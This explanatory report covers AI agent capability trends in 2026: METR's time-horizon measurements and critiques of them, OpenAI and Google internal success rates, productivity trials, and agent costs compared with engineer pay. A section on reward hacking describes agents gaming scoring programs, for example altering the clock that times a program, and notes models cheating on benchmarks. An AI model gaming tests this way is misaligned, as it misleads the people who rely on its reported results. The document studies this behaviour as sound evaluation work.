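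Because of the shape of the curve METR fits, an agent's 50% horizon can fall when its record improves. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Agents occasionally fail at trivial tasks, and allowing for those failures makes the curve shallower, so it drops to 50% only at longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by as much as 100%.

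The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. With errors this large, the tasks that appear longest are likely to include many that METR overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR thinks the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

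Witkin's *Against the METR graph* rightly criticizes METR for basing its times on a very small and biased sample of people, but it goes too far in concluding that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a typical engineer would, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the errors were proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones, which is possible because METR estimated the times for most of the long tasks.

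A mistake in the estimate of the current time horizon moves the projected dates much less than a mistake in the doubling time. If the true horizon of Mythos was 40% lower than METR's figure, the trend would reach a month-long task less than three months later at the recent pace.

### A task ten times as long may not be ten times as hard

The extrapolation assumes that every doubling of task length is the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians at Berkeley, tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from which AI systems had solved it, and comparing that difficulty with the time people needed. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need, while Nguyen and Fithian fitted the shape of that relationship to the data.

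They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, the straight line works fairly well. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version also better predicted results on groups of tasks they had left out of the calculation.

This matters for the growth rate since 2024. METR measured GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that year, at about 5 minutes. Going from 5 minutes to Opus 4.5's 320 took six doublings, and about 2.6 of them were below 30 minutes, where progress was easy. Some of the fast growth may therefore reflect easier progress on those tasks rather than faster improvement in AI. The later gains don't have this problem. Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly match METR's for the strongest models, and the two researchers don't dispute that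 the horizons have grown exponentially.

They also calculated a simple ability score for each system, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, so the chart may be a good record of how fast AI has improved even where its hours are misleading.

The range beyond 30 hours is a bigger concern, because the January collection had no tasks that long. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line continues there. If difficulty levels off again between two days and a month, AI could cross that range in one or two model releases. If it rises more steeply, perhaps because long projects depend on decisions whose effects show up only weeks later, each doubling would take longer than the last. METR's newer tasks begin to address this question, but timing such long tasks properly requires people to spend weeks on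 each one, so most of the lengths will probably have to be estimated.

### Passing the test without doing the work

An agent can sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to make a program run faster might alter the clock that times it, which raises the score without making the program any faster.

METR searches for such cases with AI models and keywords, and several people review the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary. When it revised its task collection in January, it removed or rewrote some that were too easy to exploit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that comparisons still became harder later in 2026, as the strongest models began to exceed the benchmark's range or cheat on it.

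A small amount of cheating can noticeably change the measured time horizon. Suppose an agent honestly passes 40% of its runs on 16-hour tasks and passes another 10% by cheating. Its 50% horizon is 16 hours if both count as successes, but 10.7 hours if only the honest passes count, with a β of 1. The lower figure may be too low, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks properly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Neither number is clearly right, and the gap between them widens as models get better at finding shortcuts.

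The stricter number is more useful to employers, because an engineer who has to check whether an agent fixed a bug or just disabled the test saves less time than the benchmark score would imply.

### Whether reinforcement learning caused a temporary surge

The faster growth since 2024 began around the time developers started training models heavily with reinforcement learning. If that caused the acceleration, it may not last, because reinforcement learning started from a very small share of training compute.

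Suppose a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, and its total training compute grows fivefold a year. If it raises the share to 10% the next year, compute for reinforcement learning grows 50-fold. If it raises the share to 50% the year after, that compute grows another 25-fold. From then on the share can at most double, so compute for reinforcement learning soon can't grow faster than the total. If the fast growth in task length came from this expansion, growth in task length should slow in 2026 or 2027.

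Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Progress on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools, didn't speed up. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of test, but warns that it has only about a year of earlier data for comparison, too little to be sure of detecting a change. The weak results on METR's judgment tasks also fit the explanation.

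The predicted slowdown hasn't clearly arrived, however. METR's November estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, is longer than its January estimate of 89 days for the period since 2024, but the difference is small and the tasks are different. Developers can also improve reinforcement learning without more compute, for instance by building better practice tasks. AI may now be speeding up the research too, which could offset some of the slowdown.

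A slowdown would only modestly delay AI's ability to finish month-long tasks. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from May to November 2026 and then went back to doubling every 7 months, AI would reach an even chance of finishing a month-long task around November 2027. That is six months later than if the fast pace continued and six months earlier than at the slow pace throughout.

### What the trend shows about computing

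METR's calculation uses only task lengths and success rates, and METR then plots the results by each model's release date. The trend shows how task length has grown over time, but because the calculation leaves out computing, it doesn't show how much of the growth came from larger training runs. Training compute, efficiency, data, reinforcement learning and the tools around the models all improved in the same years.

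A rough comparison suggests that task length is only loosely tied to training compute. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, each doubling of compute went with about 0.8 doublings of task length on the trend since 2019, but about 1.4 at the recent pace. Either something other than training compute changed, or developers began to use it more productively.

Marcus argues that much of the recent gain probably came from tools such as code interpreters and programs that check the model's work, rather than from larger models. The source of the gain matters for forecasts because a company can add a tool to an agent without new chips, but it may not find another tool that helps as much.

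The length of task an agent can finish also depends on how much inference compute it can use. METR limits the number of tokens in each run and checks whether the limit was high enough, but a time horizon doesn't show how much compute the agent used, so two models with the same horizon could have very different running costs.

Whitfill and colleagues' comparisons within model families are better evidence that training compute matters, but they don't show what would happen to the whole trend if computing grew more slowly. Training runs kept getting larger throughout the period METR's chart covers, so the chart has no example of a slowdown.

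## How AI performs on real software work

METR measures its time horizon on tasks that a program can score, but much of the work in a software company is messier. Witkin quotes METR as saying that its tasks never involve other agents and rarely limit the agent's resources or penalise it for a mistake. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, goals can change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. In 2026, OpenAI and Google began publishing how often their agents succeed at the work their own staff give them.

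### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's data covers coding agents in its research organisation, which includes researchers and people who build infrastructure or manage projects. For its September 2026 report, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and any result based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

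In November, OpenAI extended the data to October, using an updated method that counted only tasks that agents finished without human help. Success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. According to the September report, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the previous six months.

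In the same September report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents were failing about two thirds of tasks that would take a person less than a day. This doesn't necessarily contradict the announcement, because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI's definition sets no minimum success rate.

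Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The rates below cover August to mid-October. Most come from OpenAI, but those for technical questions and training environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
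| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The two lowest rates are for building software, the part of the job that people usually expect AI to take over first. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* shows a similar pattern in broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Task length may explain some of the difference, since answering a question usually takes less time than writing a serving system.

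OpenAI's researchers say that agents still have poor judgment about research and write poor-quality software. They also say that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to fix. People still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), when researchers named main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

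Even so, staff value the agents highly. In one poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. An Automated Coder would have to be worth as much as all of a company's software engineers, so OpenAI's agents seem to fall well short of that milestone. The comparison is loose, though, because the question was hypothetical and covered whole research teams rather than just engineers.

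### Google's results

Google published a similar chart of success rates with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. Ramez Naam, who uses both companies' data in his critique of the benchmarks, reports that Google's agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show how fast the agents are improving.

Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI is automating some parts of the research while people remain involved. But at the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the lab's faster progress to AI that helps to improve AI, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because faster steps within the research could help a lab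 without speeding up the whole process much. The safety report deserves more weight because it is a formal assessment, whereas Kavukcuoglu was giving an interview about products that compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Argon does far better on benchmarks than one would expect from the nine-minute figure. It scored 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long software tasks, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*.

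It also does some very large jobs inside Google, where teams of agents are translating older programs into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The largest of these programs, the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system, has more than 800,000 lines, according to StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon*. Other agents studied memory use across Google's data centres and made changes that freed more than 300 tebibytes.

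These jobs suit AI because their results are easy to check. A translated program should behave like the original, and an engineer can measure how much memory a change has freed. Google still audits the translations by machine and by hand, and tests them before putting them into use. Agents with an 80% horizon of nine minutes can therefore be useful for longer jobs, but people can't expect them to get an average longer job right four times out of five.

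### How far real work lags behind the benchmarks

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 article by Naam, examines the gap between benchmarks and real work. Naam uses a rule of thumb that a model's 80% time horizon doubles with every 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This gives roughly 6 hours for Google's model and 9 hours for OpenAI's. The companies' own data gives 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times shorter.

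Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. He concludes that the charts are badly misleading about what AI can do and how fast it will improve.

If the time horizon for real work grew as fast as the one on benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would put real work only about 18 months behind. That is about five doublings at METR's recent pace of one every 3.6 months. Forecasts therefore depend more on Naam's claim about growth than on his claim about the size of the gap.

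Part of the gap probably comes from how METR and the companies estimate human time. METR timed people who had never seen the code, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knew it might have been up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI and Google estimated the time for someone who already knows the code, a tenfold correction would shrink the gaps to about 3-fold and 4-fold. Agents on real work would then be only six or seven months behind. But tenfold is the top of the range, and the companies may not have based their estimates on someone who knows the code.

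The choice of an 80% threshold makes an even larger difference, because in OpenAI's data, as on METR's tasks, the 80% horizon is far shorter than the 50% one. METR's curve can be fitted to OpenAI's four success rates by treating the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
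| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

This calculation is rough, particularly for the 80% horizon, which is far shorter than any of the tasks used in it. But it suggests that Naam is right about growth and that his choice of threshold exaggerates the problem. At METR's recent pace, the horizon would have grown almost fourfold in those seven months. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew more slowly than that but still doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

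One possible reason is that some requests fail regardless of their length. Suppose an agent would succeed on 50% of 4-hour tasks and 80% of 1-hour tasks, with METR's slope β equal to 1. If 15% of requests at every length are impossible because the instructions are wrong or a tool is broken, the 50% horizon falls from 4 hours to 2.8 hours, but the 80% horizon falls from 1 hour to 15 minutes. If only 10% were impossible, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes. Naam tries to correct for this, but an error of five percentage points in the correction could change his result by a factor of two.

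Errors in the estimated task lengths also make the 80% horizon look shorter. If the classifier labels some 5-hour tasks as 15-minute ones, agents will seem to fail at easy work. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get hardly any harder as their length rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Both of Naam's figures are in that range, where a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in the horizon.

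Staff also decide which tasks to give the agents, and they tend to hand over harder work as the models improve. Suppose people first delegate only simple fixes, and the agents complete half of them. Later the agents complete 80% of simple fixes, so people start delegating difficult ones too, and the agents complete 20% of those. If half the requests are now difficult, the overall success rate is still 50%, even though the agents have become much better.

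Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two 3-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. In September, OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level work than before, which suggests the success rates understate the improvement. The rates could also overstate it, if staff learn which requests agents handle well and stop making the others. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that for this reason its figures don't isolate changes in ability.

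Other features of the data support Naam's argument. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed some of the messiest work, where agents may do worst. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, so the data gives little evidence of how well they decide what to build. The tasks also come from companies whose staff know AI unusually well, and agents might do worse in an ordinary business.

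Naam's evidence that the gap is growing comes from one company over about five months. The forecasters he criticises had expected some gap. He notes that METR understood the difference between its tasks and real work, and that *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, had warned about it too. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Richard Hanania has since used Naam's chart to answer a critic who cited benchmark trends as evidence that powerful AI is close.

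Naam's data is good evidence that the benchmark horizon is a poor estimate of how long a job an engineer can safely leave to an agent. It is much weaker evidence for the factors of 33 and 41, which would shrink considerably with reasonable changes to the threshold or to the estimates of human time.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

An AI agent's code can pass every test and still be something nobody wants to keep. METR studied this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), by Parker Whitfill and colleagues. They asked maintainers of some of the open-source projects in SWE-bench, the standard software benchmark, to review AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them.

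The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Some changes broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem, and others were just badly written. This figure already allows for inconsistent reviewing, because the researchers had the maintainers also judge human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

If an agent passes the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers would accept half of those changes, only 40% of its attempts are ready to use. But the study gave each agent one attempt and no feedback. A human programmer's first version often needs corrections too, and an agent given a reviewer's comments can try again within minutes. The rejection rate is therefore a better measure of how much work remains after the tests pass than of what agents cannot do.

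The agents in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer models may do better. OpenAI's researchers still complained about software quality in November 2026, which suggests the problem hasn't gone away.

### Whether developers get faster

An agent that often fails can still save time, as long as checking its work is quick. Suppose a change takes an engineer 6 hours by hand, while writing the request and checking the result takes 1 hour. When the agent fails, the engineer does the whole job. With OpenAI's October success rate of 35% for tasks of this length, the average time is

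1 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.9 hours

so the engineer works about 1.2 times as fast as without AI. With the March rate of 13%, the average is 6.2 hours, and the engineer would have been better off not using the agent. In practice people can correct an agent partway through or use some of a failed attempt, which improves these results. Missing a mistake makes them worse.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a controlled trial that METR ran in early 2025, when models were much weaker. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

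The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. This misjudgment is a good reason to be careful with surveys like OpenAI's, in which staff judge how useful their agents are.

The trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps developers in late 2026, because by April the longest time horizon was already about 16 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers also knew their projects very well, so AI had less to add. Developers working on unfamiliar code might have saved time even with early 2025 models.

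METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) includes results from a follow-up trial, published that month, as part of METR's work on measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast. New recruits took about 4% less time, making them about 1.04 times as fast. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain.

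The true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most.

Suppose every task takes a developer an hour by hand, and AI makes them three times as fast on half of their tasks and no faster on the rest. Two tasks, one of each kind, take 2 hours without AI and 1 hour 20 minutes with it, so the developer is 1.5 times as fast overall. If they submit only the tasks where AI doesn't help, the trial will show no speed-up. The speed-up is also hard to measure for developers who run several agents at once, because it's unclear how much of their time each task took.

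METR therefore treated the results as weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and began redesigning its experiments. The problem will get worse as agents improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

Researchers can study records of finished work without recruiting volunteers. Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa analysed the public code of OpenAI's Codex for Epoch AI in July 2026. They found that the share of working days on which a contributor merged code representing a very large amount of effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later.

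This is better evidence than a count of lines, because a long but trivial change shouldn't qualify. But a moderate rise in everybody's output can cause a large rise in the number of exceptional days, so the result doesn't mean that contributors became four times as productive. If the logarithm of daily output follows a bell curve, and one standard deviation is a factor of 2, an average gain of about 1.6 times would raise the share from 2% to 8%. If one standard deviation is a factor of 4, it would take a gain of about 2.5 times.

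Epoch AI's analysis also has no comparison group. The team or its projects may have changed during the year, and the people who build Codex are probably unusually good at using it. OpenAI's internal records have the same problem. Experiments per researcher reached a new high in August 2026, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025.

The clearest change at OpenAI may be that its researchers ask each other for less help. Posts to one of the main technical support channels have fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel with a matching rise. Attendance has dropped at the regular sessions that several teams held to help colleagues fix their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

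## What AI software work costs compared with an engineer

An agent that can do an engineer's work won't replace the engineer if it costs more. The price of any given level of ability falls every year, but the newest agents use more computation on each task. Whether agents are affordable therefore depends on whether the task needs the best model available or last year's best.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

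Companies charge for models by the token, with a higher price for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). In an early study, Epoch AI found that the cost of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Its estimates for other performance targets ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. But token prices can be misleading, because reasoning models write far more tokens than other models to answer the same question.

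Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out the cost of running a whole benchmark instead. They collected the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, then multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. The tests covered science questions, competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified, a version of the standard software benchmark. For each one, they fitted this equation:

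log(price) = β0 + β1 × log(s / (1 − s)) + β2 × t

Here s is the model's score and t is the date, so β2 gives the rate at which the price changes for models with the same score. The researchers left out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price, since few customers would choose it. The price of reaching a given score fell each year by a factor of 5.3 in science, 11.7 in mathematics and 4.7 in software.

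Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which any company can host, so hosts can't charge much more than the computing costs them. Prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year in science and 4.7-fold in mathematics. The cost of the same hardware performance fell about 30% a year, so each dollar bought 1.43 times as much (1/0.7). Dividing by 1.43 leaves a yearly efficiency gain of 3.2-fold in science and 3.3-fold in mathematics, or about 3-fold.

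The evidence for software is much weaker. Epoch AI had tested almost no open models on SWE-bench Verified, so the researchers couldn't separate out the effect of competition there. Their 4.7-fold estimate comes from 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold yearly fall to a rise of nearly 50%. The 3-fold figure also describes only the best-value models. With all open models included, the efficiency gain was 1.9-fold in mathematics, and there was no gain in science.

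More recent work by Epoch AI estimates that the overall cost has been falling very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about 3-fold in eight months, which is about 5-fold a year.

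### The newest agents use more computation

Over the same period, the price of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the progress in science coincided with higher spending on each test. In software, about a fifth did, though this estimate again comes from 13 data points.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimates what AI agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. It uses a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results. The chart shows how the length of task an agent can finish rises with the money spent on it, and puts the cost of a human engineer at about $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks, but $120 on 2-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour of human work on tasks at the limit of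 its ability, which it failed half the time.

Ord suspects that the chart overstated the costs of OpenAI's models, perhaps by several times, because METR had estimated some of the prices. The shape of the curves is more reliable than the dollar amounts. Each agent was cheapest on tasks well below its limit, and extra spending eventually stopped helping. Work at an agent's time horizon may therefore not be worth paying for, even if the agent can do it.

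The two trends are compatible. For example, at $120 an hour, GPT-5's attempt at a 2-hour task cost $240 in August 2025. If the price of that ability has since fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, the same attempt would cost between $11 and $28 in December 2026. But an employer would still pay far more for a model working at the limit of what AI can now do.

METR (2026) compared people and agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contestants suggested that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then had agents try to improve a record from March 2026, and looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent.

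The results ranged from nothing to about $3,000, even though METR spent more than $10,000 on the runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did. METR thinks agents find certain kinds of improvement cheaply and then run out, so doubling the spending doesn't double the gain. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens would have saved little. METR's setup was probably wasteful, but METR doubts that a better one would have found many more improvements.

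### Prices in 2026

During 2026, prices fell much more for small models than for the best ones. Most of the prices below come from the programmer Simon Willison's blog, and the earlier price for Opus comes from The Decoder. All are in dollars per million tokens, input first, then output.

| Models | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Fall in output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Luna (smallest) | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 92% |
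| Anthropic's Haiku (smallest) | $1 / $5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 90% |
| OpenAI's Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 | 67% |
| Anthropic's Opus | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 | 20% |
| Anthropic's Fable (most expensive) | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 | 20% |

Each row compares successive versions, so buyers in the autumn usually got a better model as well as a lower price. Some of the savings came from AI. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the code that runs its models, which helped cut serving costs by 20%.

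A lower token price doesn't always make a task cheaper. Artificial Analysis publishes the cost of running its full set of tests on each model. In October, Claude Opus 5.5's tokens cost 60% less than GPT-6 Astra's, but running the tests cost $8,708 on Opus 5.5 and $5,324 on Astra. The tests cost $13,129 on Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same token prices as Astra. When Fable 5 came out in June, it cost twice as much to test as Opus 4.8 and scored only 5.7% higher, according to The Decoder.

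Other changes affect the cost of software work in particular. Claude Sonnet 5 has the same token prices as its predecessor but splits text into more tokens, so a Python file that Willison tested cost 28% more to read. The price of Claude Haiku 5.5 rises fivefold for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, a length that agents often reach. But agents resend much of the same history to the model at every step, and OpenAI cut its price for rereading saved text from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens with GPT-6.2 Astra.

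### When delegating pays

An employer deciding whether to give a task to an agent has to consider the cost of the run (c), the cost of checking the result (r), the chance that the agent succeeds (p), and the cost of having a person do the task (H). The employer always pays c + r. If the agent fails, the employer pays H as well. Delegating is therefore cheaper when

c + r + (1 − p)H < H

which simplifies to

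c + r < pH

At METR's rate of $150 an hour, an engineer costs $450 (H) for a three-hour task. With OpenAI's 46% success rate for tasks of this length, delegating the task to AI avoids an expected 0.46 × $450 = $207 (pH) of that cost. Delegating saves money only if running the AI and checking its work cost less than $207 together.

The table compares an expensive run that takes half an hour to check with a cheap run that takes an hour and a half.

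| Case | Run | Check | Success rate | Limit (pH) | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive run | $180 | $75 | 46% | $207 | −$48 |
| Half the price | $90 | $75 | 46% | $207 | $42 |
| Twice the success rate | $180 | $75 | 92% | $414 | $159 |
| Slow check | $10 | $225 | 46% | $207 | −$28 |
| Half the price | $5 | $225 | 46% | $207 | −$23 |
| Twice the success rate | $10 | $225 | 92% | $414 | $179 |

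Halving the price of the expensive run turns a loss into a saving. But when checking takes an hour and a half, halving the price saves only $5, and the employer would lose money even if the agent were free. Only quicker checking or a higher success rate would prevent that loss. As token prices fall, checking makes up more of the total cost, so reliability becomes more important relative to cheap computing.

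The rule leaves out the cost of mistakes the checker misses. If one run in 20 contains a missed mistake that later costs $2,000 to fix, that adds an average of $100 to every run, about half the limit.

A second attempt costs another c + r, so it saves money only if its chance of success is more than (c + r)/H. With a $90 run and a $75 check, that chance must be at least 37%. An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks might fall below 37% on its second try, because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

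Willison had Claude Fable write most of a new release of sqlite-utils, his database tool, and put the cost at about $149, which would buy about an hour of an engineer's time at METR's rate. The figure leaves out his time directing and checking the work. Going by the rule, that time could easily have cost more than the tokens.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend

In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The median had been about $600 in mid-August and $1,500 in September. At $150 an hour, an eight-hour day of human work costs $1,200, so agents cost twice as much as a human for the median researcher and 19 times as much at the 90th percentile.

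Much of this spending pays for agents working in parallel. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The agents' combined running time reached 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 3.1 in August. Spending rose about fourfold in that period while running time less than doubled, so the cost of an hour of agent work seems to have about doubled. The comparison is rough because the spending figures are medians and the August running time is an average. Researchers may have switched to more expensive models, or the agents may have used more tokens per hour.

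The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI priced its researchers' usage at the rates it charges customers, so these amounts don't show what the company pays. PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years* (2025) covers a report that OpenAI kept 70% of its revenue in October 2025 after paying to run models for its paying users. If the same margin applied to its researchers' usage, $2,400 of agent work would cost about $720 to run.

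That margin is a year old and averages over consumer subscriptions and business customers, so $720 is only a rough guide. It may also understate the full cost to OpenAI. When chips are scarce, OpenAI can't serve a customer with the chips that run a researcher's agents. If the customer would have paid the list price, OpenAI gives up close to $2,400 in revenue.

The median respondent to OpenAI's staff survey thought agents were worth 40% of their team's headcount, or about 0.4 of a colleague per researcher. If so, agents at the list price of $2,400 a day per researcher are worthwhile only if a researcher costs more than $2,400/0.4 = $6,000 a day. At a running cost of $720, the threshold falls to $1,800 a day, or $225 an hour, which is much more plausible for a leading AI company. In a separate question, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents.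 The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that usage on this scale makes sense mainly for a company that doesn't pay list prices.

Spending can't keep growing this fast for long either. In early October, Epoch AI found that it was doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow roughly 4,000-fold in a year, whereas the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

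### The spending surge of spring 2026

Other companies had already found out how expensive agents could be. In early May, many were encouraging "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible, and some ranked staff by how much they used it. According to a Business Insider investigation summarised in The News International's *AI is reshaping software engineering, here's what developers say* (2026), by late May Uber's chief operating officer was complaining about the cost and Amazon had ended its internal ranking. In June, companies turned to controlling their spending.

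Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. Accenture told its staff to stop using AI for basic tasks after people outside engineering ran up large bills on jobs such as turning PDFs into slides. The research firm Gartner projected that token costs could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028.

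These overruns are weak evidence that the agents weren't worth the money. Willison notes that Uber must have set its budget in 2025, before anyone could know how popular coding agents would become. Rankings also reward people for using tokens, even if they produce nothing useful.

Uber's response is a better guide to what the tools are worth to a large employer. It limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool. Willison calculates that an engineer who used two tools to the limit would spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the $330,000 median pay for Uber's American software engineers. At that level, the tools would cover their cost if they made an engineer about 11% more productive. The limit is far below the cost of having agents do most of an engineer's job at OpenAI's level of use, since the median OpenAI researcher would reach it in less than a day.

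Running agents continuously costs more. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes how Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, ran 100 agents at about $13,000 each a month, nearly half the monthly pay of the median Uber engineer. Optimised settings would cut the cost to about $3,000 per agent, which suggests that many companies could spend far less without waiting for cheaper models.

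ITPro reports that the average price in one index of token spending fell from more than $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents in early September. Part of the drop may come from customers switching to cheaper models rather than from lower prices for the same model. Drew Breunig, a writer quoted by Willison, described such a switch after Fable 5 came out. Until then, developers could wait for a better model at the same price or less. Fable was so expensive, and cheaper models were good enough for so much of the work, that developers began to choose a model for each job.

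### Usage limits and subsidised plans

The shortage of computing affected software companies mostly through usage limits. In April, GitHub tightened the limits on its Copilot coding assistant and restricted Claude Opus 4.7 to its $39-a-month plan. It said long agent sessions now used far more computing than it had designed its plans for. Copilot had been charging by the request, so GitHub earned no more from a request that ran an agent for hours than from a quick question.

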